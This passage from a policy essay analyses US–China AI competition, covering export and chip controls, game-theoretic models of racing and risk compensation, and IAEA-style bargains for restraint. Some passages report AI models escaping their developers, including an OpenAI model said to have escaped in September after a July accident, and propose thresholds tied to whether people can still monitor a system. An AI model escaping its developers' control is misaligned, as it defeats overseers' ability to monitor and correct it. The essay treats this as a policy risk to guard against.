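Altman offered a partial solution in his speech to the Security Council, calling for rapid incident reports and secure channels between governments, infrastructure operators and technical experts. As in Ding's model, a confidential report can help defenders without showing competitors how advanced a laboratory is. Altman also wanted common testing standards so that countries could compare evidence and verify each other's compliance. Secrecy would hinder this second proposal, because a government cannot verify a rival's compliance without access to the evidence.

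Governments have the least reason to disagree with regulators about protecting models from theft, since a stolen model could help a rival catch up and help criminals attack either country. But a state worried mainly about foreign spies might spend heavily on stopping them and too little on preventing its own models from escaping. Both kinds of security take researchers' time, and strict secrecy also makes it harder to admit inspectors.

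Racing and regulation conflict more sharply over China's open-weight models. Publishing a model wins users around the world, which helps Chinese companies compete, but anyone who downloads it can strip out its safeguards. Anthropic makes this criticism, and says Chinese laboratories now seem to be keeping their best models private. That would reduce the danger of misuse, but it would also end the easiest way for Americans to measure what Chinese models can do.

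The controls China proposed on 16 October 2026 could have a similar effect. They cover 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. They would apply to deploying restricted models overseas, but not to foreigners using them through websites or apps. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry named preventing misuse as one aim and said most AI technology could still be exported freely. Technology that is already public would be exempt, and open-source exports would need only a simpler licence.

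The draft export list could serve both racing and regulation. A licence requirement lets Beijing hold back models that could help terrorists or the United States. If officials used it mainly to keep models from the United States, foreign testers would see less of China's best work. Companies already have to register exports of the listed technologies while the final list is pending, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

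### Would a secure American lead make agreement easier?

The United States introduced its first sweeping controls on advanced chips for China in October 2022 and later tightened them. In April 2025 it blocked sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier rules. It has since allowed some sales of advanced chips. A government that wants to win has obvious reasons to keep these chips from its rival, but it may also want the revenue, or want the rival to depend on American suppliers. A regulator might prefer that China buy foreign chips that inspectors can track rather than make its own, because Chinese-made chips would not appear in any foreign company's sales records.

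Anthropic argues that strict controls would make the world safer. It wants Washington to close loopholes in the chip rules and stop Chinese companies from training their models on the output of American ones. It says this could secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028, which would reduce the pressure on American companies and officials to cut corners. In its view, talks with China on AI safety are most likely to be productive when the United States has a large advantage.

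*A Costly Illusion of Control*, a 2025 essay in the Cairo Review, argues the opposite. It says the controls have turned AI into a contest that only one country can win, and that this has blocked an international safety regime, which cannot work without China. It adds that if Beijing believes American companies are close to AGI, it might attack data centres or move against Taiwan, where most of the best chips are made. The essay also quotes Dario Amodei's 2017 warning, made before he co-founded Anthropic, that a US–China race could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes".

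The first of the two links in Anthropic's argument is only partly sound. The controls have made computing power scarce in China. Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei would produce only 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and executives at leading Chinese laboratories describe the shortage as a major constraint. But after four years of controls, Chinese models are still only months behind American ones. Anthropic blames loopholes and copying, and it may be right. The lead might also have vanished without the controls. But no government has yet shown that export rules can produce a lead of one or two years. Anthropic would also benefit commercially from weaker Chinese competitors.

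The Cold War offers little support for the second link, from a large lead to agreement. The superpowers agreed on the hotline and a partial test ban in 1963, when the United States was far ahead in long-range missiles, but they froze missile numbers only once the two sides were much closer. Rivals may cooperate modestly when one has a large lead, but a state that is far behind has little reason to accept a limit that keeps it there. Trump's remark about brakes also suggests that the leading state may use its advantage as an excuse to avoid limits.

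Critics of the chip controls also overstate their case. The controls did not prevent the talks in Geneva in 2024, that year's joint statement on nuclear weapons, or the dialogue agreed in September 2026. They did not start the rivalry either, since China had already set a goal in 2017 of leading the world in AI by 2030. The Cairo Review describes China's 2025 restrictions on rare earths as retaliation for American technology controls, but the restrictions also followed steep new American tariffs.

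The controls have probably made the rivalry worse without making talks impossible. The evidence so far does not show that the controls bring the two governments closer to limits on AI. One largely untested use of them is to offer China more chips in return for inspections or restraint.

### When safer technology encourages bolder use

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a draft paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), shows how safety research can backfire, even though it looks like the one area where racing and regulation never conflict. In its model, two states want to be the first to gain a lasting advantage from a new technology. Each learns more about the technology over time and can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker and safer version, or wait. Research eventually makes the technology completely safe.

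A disaster costs both states 1, while losing the race costs a state only its level of enmity, which is between 0 and 1. In one of the paper's examples, enmity is 0.3, the weaker version carries a 5 percent risk of disaster each time the leader uses it, and one state starts ahead. Solving the model with those settings gives these results:

| Risk each time a state uses its most powerful version | What the two states do | Overall risk of disaster |
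|---|---|---|
| 22% | Both wait, and use the weaker version if they draw level | 4% |
| 18% | The leader uses the weaker version and the laggard waits, but both use the most powerful one if they draw level | 9% |
| 16% | Both use their most powerful version at once | 17% |

Reducing the danger of the most powerful version from 22 to 16 percent makes a disaster more than four times as likely overall, because both states are then tempted to use it and the reduction is too small to offset the added use. Even if further research brought the danger down to just above 5 percent, the overall risk would be slightly higher than when both states were too frightened to use it. Economists call this risk compensation, as when a driver goes faster because the car has better brakes.

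The effect is strongest when states are holding back. If enmity is high and they are already using their most powerful systems, making those systems safer simply lowers the risk. Companies already use their best models, so commercial AI fits this case fairly well, and sharing safety research between the United States and China is probably still worthwhile. Stafford and colleagues worry more about weapons such as fully autonomous robots, which major armies had held back for fear of mistakes. A modest advance in reliability might persuade a government to deploy them too soon.

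OpenAI's experience in 2026 somewhat resembles this. The company upgraded its security after the July accident and continued some training, and a model escaped again in September. This does not prove risk compensation, because OpenAI might have continued training without the upgrades. But it shows why a threshold should require evidence that a safeguard is sufficient, not only that a laboratory has improved it.

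In the same model, a state far behind with little chance of winning gives up. A state that is behind but still has a chance may gamble on technology it barely understands. Unusually, the model predicts that this state becomes more careful if it catches up, because it can then get the same performance from a version it understands better.

Whether the laggard gambles depends on the level of enmity. In another of the paper's settings, the laggard's technology has a small chance of winning each time it is used. If enmity is 0.95, the laggard gambles, and the overall risk of disaster is about 41 percent while one state is behind and 7 percent once they are level. If enmity is 0.5, the laggard prefers to wait, and the risk is about 7 percent in both cases.

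Emery-Xu and colleagues found almost the reverse, that a decisive race is most dangerous at parity. In their model, each state has one chance to choose how careful to be. In the model discussed here, states can wait for better knowledge, and evenly matched rivals both have a fair chance of winning safely. The difference matters for chip controls, which could make both countries safer if they push China from close behind to hopelessly behind. If they leave China behind but still capable, and also more hostile, they could produce the most dangerous combination in this model. The present gap of several months looks more like the second case.

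### Trading knowledge for restraint

A leader could also offer its rival something for staying out of the race. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), also a draft, models such a bargain. The laggard stops its own research towards a decisive breakthrough. In return, the leader hands over an older discovery each time it makes a new one. The gap stays the same, the laggard benefits from technology it did not have to develop, and only one state runs risky experiments. If either breaks the deal, both go back to racing.

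The bargain depends on the size of the gap between the two states. In the paper's main example, each period of research has a 40 percent chance of producing a discovery, and one discovery in ten is the decisive breakthrough. Without a deal, both states would keep racing however far apart they were.

- **One discovery apart:** the laggard refuses, because it has a good chance of overtaking.
- **Two apart:** both accept.
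- **Three or more apart:** the leader refuses, because it will probably win anyway.

Higher stakes can make a deal possible. If the harm to a state from losing is 1 per period instead of 4, the laggard is willing to stop however far behind it is, but the leader no longer fears a race enough to share anything. In other cases, a wide gap is enough to prevent a race. When ordinary technical progress is worth little, a distant laggard gives up without being offered anything, and when accidents are very harmful, the leader keeps sharing to stop the laggard from causing them.

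This complicates Anthropic's case for a larger lead, because a wider gap makes the laggard more willing to settle but the leader less willing to offer anything. Nobody knows how many of the model's discoveries correspond to seven months of AI progress, so the model cannot be used to determine whether the United States and China are now too close or too far apart.

Stafford and Trager also explain why paying a rival to stop may not work. A single large payment fails because the laggard can take the money and race. Regular payments can fail because the leader pulls further ahead until it no longer needs to pay. The laggard expects this, so it does not stop. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to resume racing, which gives the leader a reason to keep paying. By the same reasoning, a large shipment of chips would be a poor reward, since China could use them to race. Access to American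 data centres would be easier to withdraw, but it would leave China dependent on American goodwill.

A bargain can hold even if the leader cannot see whether the laggard is secretly doing research, for instance when the breakthrough is probably far off or accidents are very damaging. It can also hold if the laggard cannot see what the leader has discovered, provided the leader hands over something on a fixed schedule. Stafford and Trager still expect real agreements to need some way to detect cheating on a large scale.

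Their historical example is the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. States without nuclear weapons promised not to build them and gained access to civilian nuclear technology. The superpowers' first draft did not promise this access, and they added it after other governments objected. Several of those governments could have built a bomb within a decade, which made them worth persuading. About 40 countries can now build nuclear weapons, and nine have done so.

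The treaty is encouraging but imperfect evidence. Some studies that Stafford and Trager cite find that states receiving civilian nuclear help became more likely to seek weapons, though one also finds that joining the treaty made states less likely to do so. The bargain would be harder to copy for AI. A power station and a bomb need different materials, which inspectors can check, but knowledge that improves a commercial model may improve a military one just as much. The treaty also worked mainly on countries that were not superpowers.

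### When a threshold would ease the conflict

A shared threshold would ease the conflict most if it burdened both states equally, so that neither gained by being less careful. Suppose the United States reaches an agreed capability level today and China reaches it in seven months. The table shows how different rules would affect the American lead.

| Rule at the threshold | United States can use its system | China can use its system | American lead |
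|---|---|---|---|
| None | Now | Month 7 | 7 months |
| Six months of safety checks for each state | Month 6 | Month 13 | 7 months |
| Six months of checks for the United States only | Month 6 | Month 7 | 1 month |
| A halt until both have arrived and agreed on safeguards | Month 7 or later | Month 7 or later | None |

Washington would find equal safety checks easiest to accept, because they preserve its lead. Beijing would prefer the halt. A regulator might prefer it too, since it allows more time for safety research. But Washington would have to give up its advantage under a halt, so it would need something in return, such as confidence that China would not secretly continue. Equal checks would fail if one side's inspectors were lenient, since a quick approval in one country would bring back the pressure to skimp on safety in the other.

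Agreement would be easier if the threshold marked a danger to the state that crosses it. Neither government wants an AI that escapes its developers, so a limit based on whether people can still monitor a system gives even a racing state a reason to comply. OpenAI has proposed something like this for the first of its perplexity limits. In *People must remain in control of the future*, the post announcing those limits, Altman and Greg Brockman argue both for limiting superintelligence and for continuing to build smarter AI. A rule based on monitoring could serve both aims if better safeguards allowed a laboratory to continue its work.

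A threshold that marks the start of dominance would encourage racing. Stafford and Trager distinguish between knowing where a rival stands and knowing exactly what it takes to win. They think the second kind of knowledge causes much of the extra danger in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, because each team knows precisely what it must do to beat the others. In Stafford and Trager's own model, neither state can time a final sprint because nobody knows which discovery will be decisive. Publishing a numerical threshold could make that timing possible. For example, a cautious laboratory could use Jakub Pachocki's forecast of the loss at which transformative abilities will appear to decide when to stop, but a less cautious one could use it as a target.

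The rules for existing systems could also start a rush. If an agreement banned new models above a certain capability level from 2028 but let states keep any they already had, rival states would hurry to pass that level before the deadline. Applying the same limits to old and new systems would remove that incentive. So would agreeing beforehand that the first state to pass the level would share some of the benefits.
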